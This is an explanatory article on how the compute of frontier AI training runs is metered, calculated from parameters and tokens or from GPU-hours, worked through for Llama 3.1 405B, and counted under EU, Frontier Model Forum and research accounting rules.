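# Measuring and reporting the compute used in frontier AI training runs

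## What does it mean to measure compute at the point of delivery?

Compute is the amount of computation a task uses, or the hardware capacity that supplies it. The largest single tasks in artificial intelligence (AI) are training runs, which set a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how a system such as a chatbot responds. Developers usually run them on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training going through hardware faults, puts the common scale at tens to hundreds of thousands of GPUs running for weeks to months. Since 2023, governments have tied legal duties to the amount of compute a run uses, so someone has to work out that amount.

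The point of delivery is the boundary at which computing capacity passes from the operator of the hardware to its user. Household electricity is metered at such a boundary, and so is cloud computing, in which companies rent out computers over a network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes metering in its definition of a cloud. Under its glossary entry for *measured service*, both provider and customer can see the usage. A household meter measures the energy used, but a cloud company mostly measures how long a customer held the hardware, which doesn't show how much arithmetic the hardware did in that time.

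### Inside a training run

A language model learns by predicting text. Software feeds a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the words that follow, works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and applies the changes. It then repeats the step with new text. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split both the model and the data across thousands of chips, which exchange results during each step and synchronise at the end of it.

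Meta described one such run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The largest model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, with about 16 million tokens (words or fragments of words) in each full-size batch. Because the chips work in lockstep, one failed GPU can force the whole job to restart. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, and traced most of the unexpected ones to hardware. The software regularly saved the state of the model, so each restart lost little work, and useful training filled more than 90% of the elapsed time. The lockstep also shows in the data centre's power draw, which can swing by tens of megawatts within moments when tens of thousands of GPUs pause together.

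Such a run can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or GPU-hours, which are easy to confuse. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares a run's total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is then the car's speed. A GPU-hour is one AI chip reserved or in use for one hour, so a reserved chip that sits idle adds GPU-hours but no FLOP. Meta's H100s averaged 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s during the run, which was 38 to 43% of their peak speed. At 400 trillion FLOP/s, a GPU-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

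In practice, figures in different units for the same training run may not match, as with the Swiss language model Apertus. For the version with 70 billion parameters, *Apertus* (2025) gives an estimated 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, around 6 million GPU-hours and about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The GPU-hours are an underestimate because they omit failures, downtime and model loading time. The team calculated the electricity figure by assuming that 4,096 chips each drew 560 watts for 90 days. That amounts to 8.8 million GPU-hours, whereas 6 million GPU-hours at the same wattage would use only 3.4 gigawatt-hours.

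Training consists of pre-training and post-training. Pre-training exposes the model to a very large and varied dataset and usually takes most of the compute. Post-training refines the result, for example with smaller sets of worked tasks or human ratings of the model's answers. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. One answer takes very little compute compared with training, but Pistillo and colleagues note that a widely used model can, over its life, use far more compute for inference than for training. The same chips can do all of this work, so no one can tell from a count of chips and hours alone whether they were used for pre-training, post-training or inference.

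### One hour of computing, from the power supply to the code

Apertus is also a convenient case for following an hour of computing, because the centre that supplied the hardware has published its own account of the run. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which operates the Alps supercomputer, describes it in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026).

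An hour of compute can first be measured as electricity, and both the data centre's operator and its electricity supplier know how much energy entered the building. That figure also covers cooling, storage and every other user, and Alps hosts weather prediction and scientific simulation alongside AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, treats facility power as a coarse proxy because on its own it cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

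Inside the building, the electricity feeds a cluster, which is a group of linked computers (nodes) that can work on one task. The part of Alps that trained Apertus has 10,752 chips, four in each of its 2,688 nodes. CSCS uses software to divide these nodes among research communities, and during the Apertus campaign it temporarily moved extra nodes to the AI platform to meet release deadlines. A commercial provider records this kind of capacity on a bill as hours of a given type of hardware. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) judge billing data very hard or impossible for a customer to alter, which makes it the most tamper-resistant record in the chain. The bill doesn't show whether the chips were busy or whether the customer also rents chips from another provider.

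The job scheduler comes next. It queues requests and assigns nodes to them. On Alps the scheduler is Slurm, a widely used program, and the point of delivery is where Slurm starts the researchers' own software on the nodes it has assigned. The log shows which account held which nodes and when, but not what a job was for. It also does not necessarily show where a training run begins and ends. The Apertus scripts tracked the remaining time, saved the model shortly before each allocation expired, and continued in the next one, so one training run appears in the log as a series of separate jobs.

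Chips produce telemetry, which includes readings of their power draw, clock frequency and activity. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) uses such readings to find stretches in which a job occupies a GPU but leaves it idle, which wouldn't show up in a bill or a scheduler log. Ansari notes that the H100 also has counters for the FLOP it performs, but that they were meant for debugging and lack protection against tampering. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, likewise start from the premise that current GPUs offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust. Even a perfect counter would include operations that contributed nothing to the final model, such as steps repeated after a crash.

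The work has an identifiable purpose only at the last stage, the developer's training code. The developer knows which jobs belong to which model and can calculate the FLOP from the model's size and the number of tokens. Cloud providers, by design, do not normally inspect a customer's code or data.

| Meter | What it counts | Who holds the record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | Energy entering the building | Data-centre operator, electricity supplier | Which user or task consumed the energy |
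| Provider's bill | Type of hardware and hours | Provider and customer | Idle chips; capacity from other providers |
| Scheduler log | Nodes assigned to each job, start and end times | Whoever runs the scheduler | Purpose of the job; links between jobs; idling within a job |
| Chip telemetry | Power draw, activity and, on some chips, operations | Operator or user, depending on access | Which operations contributed to the model |
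| Training code | Tokens, steps and calculated FLOP | Developer | Failed runs, experiments and waiting time, unless the developer logs them |

Two of these meters can give very different readings even when everyone reports honestly. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the successor model, lists about 2 million GPU-hours in logged segments of its main training runs. The project's allocation over its whole duration was 9 million, more than four times as much. Either number could fairly be reported as the compute the project used. The logged figure excludes post-training, evaluation, comparison experiments, some missing phases and time when reserved chips stood idle.

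Inference adds another point of delivery. When an AI company sells access to a finished model, it becomes the supplier and meters usage in tokens rather than GPU-hours. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how AI companies and cloud platforms record the number of input and output tokens for each request and bill by that number. Tokens do not convert into GPU-hours at a fixed rate, because a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one and chips differ in how efficiently they do it.

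### Rented and owned clusters

When a developer rents its chips, the provider has the bill and usually some readings of power and network traffic, while the developer has the code and its logs. A regulator with access to both sets of records could compare them, and might catch a developer that understated its compute because the developer does not control the provider's records. Alps has this division of labour, with CSCS running the machine and research teams designing the model. But CSCS engineers also wrote chip-level code for Apertus, and the two sides published their account together, so the example is little guide to how a supplier would deal with a customer that wanted to hide something.

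A developer that owns its cluster is its own supplier. Meta trained Llama 3 on its own production clusters, with its own scheduler and training code, so it controlled four of the five meters above, and probably the data centre's power readings too. The published figures may well be right, but no independent party was present at the point of delivery, and there was no bill from another firm to check them against. Provider records do not cover hardware that a developer runs on its own premises, which Ansari names as their main weakness as a monitoring tool.

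*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects frontier companies to track compute meticulously, because they need to control costs and plan infrastructure, and identifies sorting the total by use as the main difficulty. But when a company owns its hardware, there is no independent record to check its own against. *Governing Through the Cloud* would close the legal gap by holding large owners to the same rules as providers, even where they describe the capacity as internal. Owners would then have to provide records, but independent verification would still take an auditor, a trusted device or some outside measurement.

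### Three purposes for one number

How much these details matter depends on what the measurement is used for. Under a law with a compute threshold, it determines whether a duty applies to a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Precision then matters mainly near the threshold, and a rough record can be enough in many cases. The total compute a customer received from a provider is an upper bound on any single training run there. If that total is far below the threshold and the customer has no comparable supply elsewhere, nobody needs to inspect the training code.

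Informing outsiders is more demanding in one respect. Researchers, governments and the public want to compare companies with each other and over time, so every company has to count the same things. Pistillo and colleagues found that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. If one company published the equivalent of Apertus 1.5's logged hours and another published the equivalent of the project's allocation, their figures would differ fourfold only because they had counted different things.

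A compute total reported after a training run often comes too late to help divide or limit capacity. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) distinguish total FLOP, which suits thresholds for training runs, from FLOP/s, which measures the capacity available to a customer at a given moment and suits caps on what a provider may supply. A shared computing centre has good reason to ration in GPU-hours instead, because a chip that one group has reserved is unavailable to everyone else, however little arithmetic it performs. Idle time ought therefore to count against the group's share, but not towards a legal threshold, which concerns the work that went into a model.

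### Why compute, and the case against it

The standard argument for governing AI through compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which compares compute with the other inputs and outputs of AI development. Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because they are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects. Compute is *detectable* because large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. It is *excludable* because whoever controls the chips can refuse access to them. It is also *quantifiable*, and a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Pistillo and colleagues add that a developer can estimate the compute of a run before it starts, but can test what a model can do only once the model exists.

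Detectability and excludability follow fairly directly from the physical nature of the hardware. But Sastry and colleagues seem too confident about quantifiability when they write in 2024 that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". Measuring it is easy enough once the parties have agreed on a meter and a scope, but verifying it is harder. Two years later, Ansari surveyed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report.

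Critics also object that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and so for risk, however accurately it is measured. Pistillo and colleagues, who favour compute thresholds, present much of the evidence. Better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, so a fixed amount of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Post-training techniques can add as much capability as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, at a small fraction of the cost, and extra compute during inference can raise performance further. Some specialised models, notably in biology and chemistry, could be dangerous at a scale far below any general threshold. Pistillo and colleagues therefore defend the threshold only as a first filter, which selects models for closer examination and needs regular updating.

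## How is the compute of a training run calculated?

Developers and researchers have two standard ways to estimate the FLOP used in a training run. One uses the model and the amount of text it was trained on, and the other uses the chips and how long they ran. The developer normally has the inputs for both, but an outside researcher has only what the developer chose to publish.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, is a good worked example. It dates from 2024 and is well behind today's frontier, but Meta published the inputs to both calculations, which few developers do. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues call compute reporting unusual and say that, of the companies then releasing reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods.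 The inputs are easier to find for small open models. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calculates the compute of twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from their sizes and token counts.

When a developer publishes neither set of inputs, estimates are very rough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, had to rely on second-hand reports for OpenAI's GPT-4. It classes such estimates as speculative, meaning the true value could be about 31 times higher or lower. Researchers can also estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known.

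### Counting from the model

Most of a language model's parameters are stored in matrices (tables of numbers), and running the model consists mostly of multiplying input values by these parameters. For each token, the software multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running sum. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, therefore takes two FLOP per parameter per token. Epoch counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations because chip makers usually rate their products that way, and counting it as one would halve the total.

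Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter. Suppose a parameter *w* multiplies an input *x* to give *y* = *wx*, and the software already knows that the prediction error changes at a rate *g* as *y* changes. It then calculates two more products:

- *g* × *x*, the rate at which the error changes with the parameter, which determines the update;
- *g* × *w*, the rate at which the error changes with the input, which the preceding layer needs for its own calculation.

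Each product again goes into a running sum, so each costs two FLOP and the backward pass costs four. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the same reasoning when it multiplies the cost of the forward pass by three. Changing the parameters takes some arithmetic too, but the software does it only once per batch. At Llama's batch size of 16 million tokens, the cost per token is negligible. The estimate is therefore:

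**Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training took about 2.43 × 10^12 FLOP per token, or 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which agrees with the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reports. The token count has to include repeats. In a worked example in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) counts 61 billion tokens used 164 times as 10 trillion tokens.

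The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones in the same text. This computation grows with the length of the text. The GPT-3 paper left it out because it was typically below 10% of the total. For Llama, Erben and colleagues compare the simple formula with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP and put the difference at about 6%. The difference is small because most of the training used sequences of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% used sequences of 131,000. Based on the dimensions Meta published, attention adds roughly 4% to the computation per token at the shorter length and about two-thirds at the longer one, even if the software skips all unnecessary comparisons. A run that used mostly long sequences would need the detailed count.

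In its guidelines, the Commission tries to allow for this by limiting the formula to models that are large relative to their context, the text they can take in at once. A model must have far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. For Llama's longest sequences, that threshold is about 11,000, and the model has 405 billion parameters. Practically any language model would pass. Attention's share of the compute depends instead on the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, which is 16,384 for Llama. The Commission probably meant to refer to width.

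### Sparse models and frozen parameters

The formula assumes a dense model, in which every parameter processes every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks. Only the parameters that process a token add to the compute, so ÜberWeb, Epoch, and Erben and colleagues all use the number of *active* parameters. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, needs 6 × 50 billion FLOP per token. Someone who knew only the total parameter count would overstate the model's compute twentyfold.

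Nvidia chips also support a finer-scale kind of sparsity, in which half the numbers in each small group are zero and the chip skips them. For this pattern, Erben and colleagues count only the non-zero parameters. In the hardware-based calculation, they use the chip's peak speed with this pattern instead of its usual peak speed.

Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, leaving those parameters unchanged while they train the rest. A frozen parameter needs no update, so the software can skip the first of the two backward products. That leaves four FLOP per frozen parameter per token, for a total of (2 × trained parameters + 4 × all parameters) × tokens. When Meta added image input to Llama, it froze the language model and trained an adapter that feeds image information into the language model's layers. The software still had to carry the error signal back through frozen layers to reach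 the adapter. If nothing before a frozen layer is being trained, the software can skip both backward products, leaving only the two FLOP of the forward pass.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based estimate needs no information about the model's design:

**Training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation**

The number of chips multiplied by the training time in seconds equals the GPU-hours times 3,600. The manufacturer publishes the chip's peak speed. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, the 16-bit number format Meta uses to report Llama's training speed.

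Utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into the calculations the model needs, is the difficult input to estimate. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. Epoch gives 30 to 50% as typical of large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20 to 60%. Developers normally calculate utilisation from the speed of training. For an earlier Meta model with 65 billion parameters, *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses Meta's statement that each Nvidia A100 chip processed about 380 tokens per second. At 6 × 65 billion FLOP per token, that is 148 trillion FLOP/s, just under half of the A100's peak of roughly 300 trillion, and the paper's own result is 49%.

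For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta lists 30.84 million H100-hours on the model card, the short technical description published with the model. At 40% utilisation, the total is:

30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 4.39 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's full utilization range of 38 to 43% would put the total between 4.17 and 4.72 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider guessing within Epoch's typical range would get between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Both hardware-based examples in the Commission's guidelines use 50%, which is at the top of Epoch's range and above anything Meta achieved in this run.

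The hardware estimate is not fully independent of the estimate from parameters and tokens, because developers derive utilisation from parameters and tokens. If a developer calculates utilisation by dividing 6 × parameters × tokens by the theoretical capacity of all the GPU-hours it used, then puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the result is 6 × parameters × tokens again. Comparing the two estimates can be a useful check only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as chip counters, a short sample of the run or an assumption based on similar runs.

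### Why the two Llama totals differ

The hardware-based total is 16% higher than the model-based one. Meta reports 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for the main configuration with 16,384 GPUs. At that rate, 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 26.3 million GPU-hours, which is about 4.5 million fewer than the 30.84 million Meta lists.

Interruptions probably account for a large part of the gap. Meta's utilisation figures measure speed only while training was running, so they leave out the time lost to interruptions, which was less than 10% of the total. If the GPU-hours on the model card include that time, up to 3 million of them produced no progress. Attention could account for another 1.9 million hours, since performing the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP in the detailed count would take 28.2 million hours at the same speed. Together, interruptions and attention could more than cover the gap.

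The GPU hours may also include post-training, because the model card describes them only as the time "required for training each model". Post-training would add little if Erben and colleagues are right in their rough estimate that fine-tuning on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. That estimate excludes the compute Meta used to generate and select those answers.

| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Total FLOP |
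|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.79 × 10^25 |
| Detailed count including attention | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| H100-hours at 40% utilisation | 4.39 × 10^25 |
| The same, if only 90% of the hours were productive | 3.95 × 10^25 |

The last correction brings the hardware-based figure to within 3% of the detailed count. This explanation for the gap is plausible, but Meta has not published the breakdown of hours needed to confirm it.

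Failures and idle time can cause much larger gaps in other runs. When chips repeat steps after a crash, GPU-hours increase, but the model-based estimate doesn't if the developer counts only the tokens in the final training schedule. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures reduced Llama's utilisation by only about 1%, so most of Meta's lost time may have had other causes, such as planned maintenance. They expect a failure about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, so the loss could grow with scale unless recovery gets faster.

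Idle chips mostly affect the calculation through the number of GPU-hours counted. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 GPUs, but the Llama run used at most 16,384 of them. Multiplying the number of GPUs in the whole cluster by the length of the run would overstate the GPU-hours by about half.

### Recomputation and numerical precision

The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them later. Recomputing all of them requires a second forward pass, which raises the compute from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* reproduces a formula for training time that uses the 8 FLOP figure. The formula comes from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models.

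The extra third from recomputation saves memory but doesn't improve the model's abilities. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, therefore excludes it from the total, and the Commission doesn't require developers to include it. The 6-based formula leaves it out automatically. A counter on the chip that records every operation would include it, so a run with 40% utilisation and full recomputation would appear to reach 53%. This matters little for Llama because Meta avoided recomputation when it trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens.

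Numerical precision is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Lower precision is faster. The H100's peak speed doubles from 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic to 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Epoch all count each operation as one, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues justify this by pointing out that two models trained with the same number of FLOP in different formats perform almost equally well. A developer that switches to 8-bit training can therefore reach a legal threshold in about half the chip time, if utilisation stays the same.

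Numerical precision doesn't appear in the model-based formula, but it affects the hardware-based one because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Applying the 8-bit peak to Llama's GPU-hours at 40% utilisation gives 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the correct figure. Epoch gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers reported neither the number format nor whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. These omissions alone leave a fourfold uncertainty. Many runs also mix formats. If jobs with different precision share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the lowest precision, and accept that this may overstate the total.

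They are less consistent about models built from one-bit numbers. For these, they suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16, which they get by dividing 6 by 38, the factor by which energy use falls. But using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations, and elsewhere they recommend counting all operations equally. A developer that used 0.16 would report about a fortieth as much compute as one that used 6 for a model of the same size trained on the same text.

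### Reinforcement learning

Both formulas work best for pre-training, where nearly all the computation is forward and backward passes over a fixed body of text. They work less well for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token because there is no backward pass.

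Suppose a model generates ten answers of equal length and the developer trains it on only one of them. For each token in the chosen answer, generating the ten answers takes 20 FLOP per parameter and training takes another 6. The standard formula would include only the 6 for training, which is less than a quarter of the total. If the developer trains on all ten answers, generation and training together take 8 FLOP per parameter for each trained token, and the formula leaves out a quarter of that.

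AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move by exploring many possible continuations, and about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move. Counting only the training would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

Tülu 405B is at the other extreme. It is a version of Llama that the Allen Institute for AI refined by training it on pairs of better and worse answers. The method compares the model's output with that of a fixed earlier copy, so Erben and colleagues count 6 FLOP per parameter per token for the model being trained and 2 for the copy. For 150 million tokens, the total is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Pre-training the underlying model took almost a hundred thousand times as much.

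DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 lies between these two cases. About 20% of its compute went to post-training, a share that Erben and colleagues would not have expected a year earlier. They also say they have little insight into how such training works inside companies, so 20% may not be typical.

The hardware-based method automatically includes the compute used to generate answers, as long as they come from the developer's own chips. But using a utilisation figure from pre-training would probably make the estimate too high, because a model writes an answer one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. The model-based estimate, by contrast, is too low if it leaves out the discarded answers. A developer can avoid both errors by calculating each phase separately, with its own token counts and utilisation. Whether the generated answers count towards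 the legal total is a separate question.

### Converting to H100-equivalents

Companies and data centres use many kinds of chip, and an hour on an old GPU represents much less capacity than an hour on a new one. Analysts therefore often convert a mix of chips into the number of H100s with the same rated capacity. They usually do this by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's. At the Commission's rounded figure of 300 trillion FLOP/s for the A100, one A100 counts as 0.30 H100-equivalents, so 10,000 A100s count as about 3,000.

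Epoch's estimate for ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, starts from the developer's report of about 2,500 chip-days on the Nvidia V100, which has a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Based on the chips' peak speeds, that is equivalent to about 316 H100-days. This conversion doesn't account for utilisation. Epoch assumes 30% utilisation for ImageGPT, which gives a total of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The 316 H100-days give the same total only if the H100s are also assumed to run at 30%.

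The choice of number format can change the number of H100-equivalents by a factor of two. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so it would have to run an 8-bit training job in 16-bit arithmetic. Measured against the H100's 8-bit peak, an A100 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, and 10,000 A100s count as about 1,500 H100-equivalents. This conversion suits developers that have moved to 8-bit training, while one based on both chips' 16-bit peaks suits 16-bit training. A conversion based on memory speed would give a different result again, and might be fairer for inference, where memory is often the bottleneck. A company that publishes a number of H100-equivalents therefore needs to say which rating it used, because switching ratings could double or halve its apparent capacity.

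Calculating the FLOP of a particular run does not require equivalents. The Commission's guidelines allow a provider with several types of chip to use an average peak speed, weighted by the number of each. This is accurate if all the chips ran for the same time at similar utilisation. Otherwise it is safer to calculate the FLOP for each group of chips separately and add the results.

### Reporting both estimates

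Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch's database whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so one standard deviation above the average is a factor of about 2.1. These models are unusually well documented, so the difference may well be larger for others.

Opinions differ on which method to prefer. Epoch counts operations from the model whenever it can, because hardware-based estimates usually require a guess at utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum also calls the model-based approach more precise, though it accepts both. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique, and lets a developer share chip-hours without revealing its model's design or the size of its dataset.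 The disagreement is partly about who does the calculation, since researchers outside the company usually have to guess the utilisation, which the developer may know.

For deciding whether a model crosses a legal threshold, Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use their geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together. When one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is about 1.18 times the lower one. It treats the two symmetrically, so a high estimate does not dominate as it would in an ordinary average. For Llama it is:

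√(3.79 × 10^25 × 4.39 × 10^25) ≈ 4.08 × 10^25 FLOP

The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, apparently by mistake. For Llama the harmonic mean is 4.07 × 10^25, so the inconsistency makes no practical difference here, but a regulation would have to specify which mean to use.

The geometric mean is very close to the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. This is mostly luck, because the simple formula left out attention and the hardware-based figure probably included unproductive hours. If both estimates are too low, for example because a developer left a whole phase of training out of its records, their mean will be too low as well.

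The stronger reason for reporting both is that a large discrepancy can reveal a possible problem. Erben and colleagues suggest treating estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold seems far too high, because honest estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer could understate one of its figures fivefold and still pass. A factor of two or three would be a better threshold for requesting the underlying records, though not for presuming dishonesty.

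### The European Commission's margin of error

The Commission's guidelines require only one estimate. Providers may use any method, provided that the result is, in their best judgement, "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". They are also expected to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The margin is meant to allow for practical difficulties, such as having to estimate the total before training has finished.

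For a reported total of 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value could be between 2.65 × 10^25 and 4.93 × 10^25, a range that includes all of Meta's figures in the table above. Those figures are also all well over the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the choice of method would not affect Meta's legal position.

The margin is tighter for two estimates that differ by the average factor of 1.4. The Commission defines the margin as a percentage of the reported number. If a provider reports the lower estimate and the higher one is correct, the correct figure is 40% above the reported one, which is outside the margin. In the reverse case, it is 29% below, which is just inside. Both estimates are within 20% of their geometric mean, so reporting the mean is a sensible precaution for a provider that can't tell which estimate is better.

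Compute estimates can depend heavily on the assumed utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model is trained for 370,000 H100-hours, and the guidelines assume 50% utilisation to arrive at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the true utilisation was below about 35%, which is well within the normal range, the estimate would be off by more than the permitted 30%.

Near the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the 30% margin has legal consequences. A provider could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25. If the margin holds, only an estimate below about 7.7 × 10^24 rules out a true value above the threshold. A provider whose estimate falls between that figure and 10^25 has good reason to use the detailed count and measured utilisation rather than the short formulas.

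## Which computation counts towards the total?

The chips a developer uses to train a model also run small experiments, versions of the model that the developer later abandons, and other models that write or grade its training material. Even a perfect count of the operations on those chips therefore wouldn't give the model's training compute unless someone decided which of this work to include. Four published sets of rules differ on which work that is.

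The EU's AI Act only partly settles which computation counts. Its threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble says this covers activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission judged a complete list infeasible. In its guidelines, it instead tells providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

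The Frontier Model Forum's brief leaves out compute used on discarded versions of a model because no information from them goes explicitly into the final model. It also allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

Erben and colleagues, writing for the Joint Research Centre, propose counting computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state. Developers can leave minor items out of detailed tracking if they add up to less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for them. The 20% is roughly the error that remains after averaging the two standard estimates, rounded up.

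The broadest rules come from Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They set out seven principles:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that the developer spends on the project.
2. Leave out what other people spent on resources that they have made openly available.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach.
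5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly.

The sixth principle is there because the money spent can be a poor measure of the compute used. Generating text with a model uses a lot of compute but costs less than paying people to write it, which uses none.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
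|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded branches and failed runs | Exclude | Exclude if they yield only lessons for staff | Exclude | Count |
| Scaling experiments | Not named; the reasoning on discarded branches excludes them | Exclude if they yield only lessons for staff | Exclude | Count |
| Synthetic data | Not addressed | Count unless the data are public; include rejected samples | Exclude if other models could reuse the data | Count, unless others released the data freely |
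| Teacher model in distillation | Not addressed | Exclude its training; running it is not named | Exclude its training; count running it | Count both |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Not addressed | Not named; the general rule covers them | Count | Count |
| Merged models | Count all parts if the developer trains them together | Count the training of all parts | Count each part's own training, and any shared base once | Count |
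| Safety training | Not named; no exemption | Not named; counts as a parameter update | Count | Exclude if it only reduces risk |
| Later modification by another company | Not addressed | Modifier becomes a provider above one-third of the original compute | Left open | Count the modifier's spending; a free open base model is exempt |

### Experiments and abandoned versions

Before a large run, developers train a series of small models to predict how the large one will perform. They also try different designs and drop most of them. Erben and colleagues compare this compute to earlier research in the field, which also improves a model but which no one counts towards the model's total. The Commission similarly exempts compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", including failed attempts at generating training data. It also exempts tests that only diagnose the model.

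This reasoning works well for basic research and less well for a developer that trains several complete versions and releases the best. Casper and colleagues consider that selection an integral part of development. If a company trains five candidates with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, it has used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but under the three narrower sets of rules it would report only a fifth of that. Still, the narrow figure is probably a better guide to the released model's capability, because choosing the best of five similar models improves the result less than putting all the compute into one run.

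Casper and colleagues also object to the Forum's exclusion of recomputation, which repeats forward passes to save memory. They would count every operation the hardware performs, including multiplications by zero. That brings the total closer to what a meter on the chip would record, so it should be easier to check. But two developers with equally capable models could then report quite different totals because one was short of memory and had to recompute more.

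### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are training data that a model has produced. When the data are not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the forward passes that generated them, including those for rejected samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute used for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. Public synthetic data are exempt because a developer may be unable to distinguish them from other public text.

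Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse. They liken such data to text written by people, and doubt that an auditor could work out which parts of a dataset came from a model, let alone which model. They also want a company that generates its own data to be treated like one that buys it. These concerns are reasonable, but Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion conflicts with the Act's recital, which names synthetic data generation.

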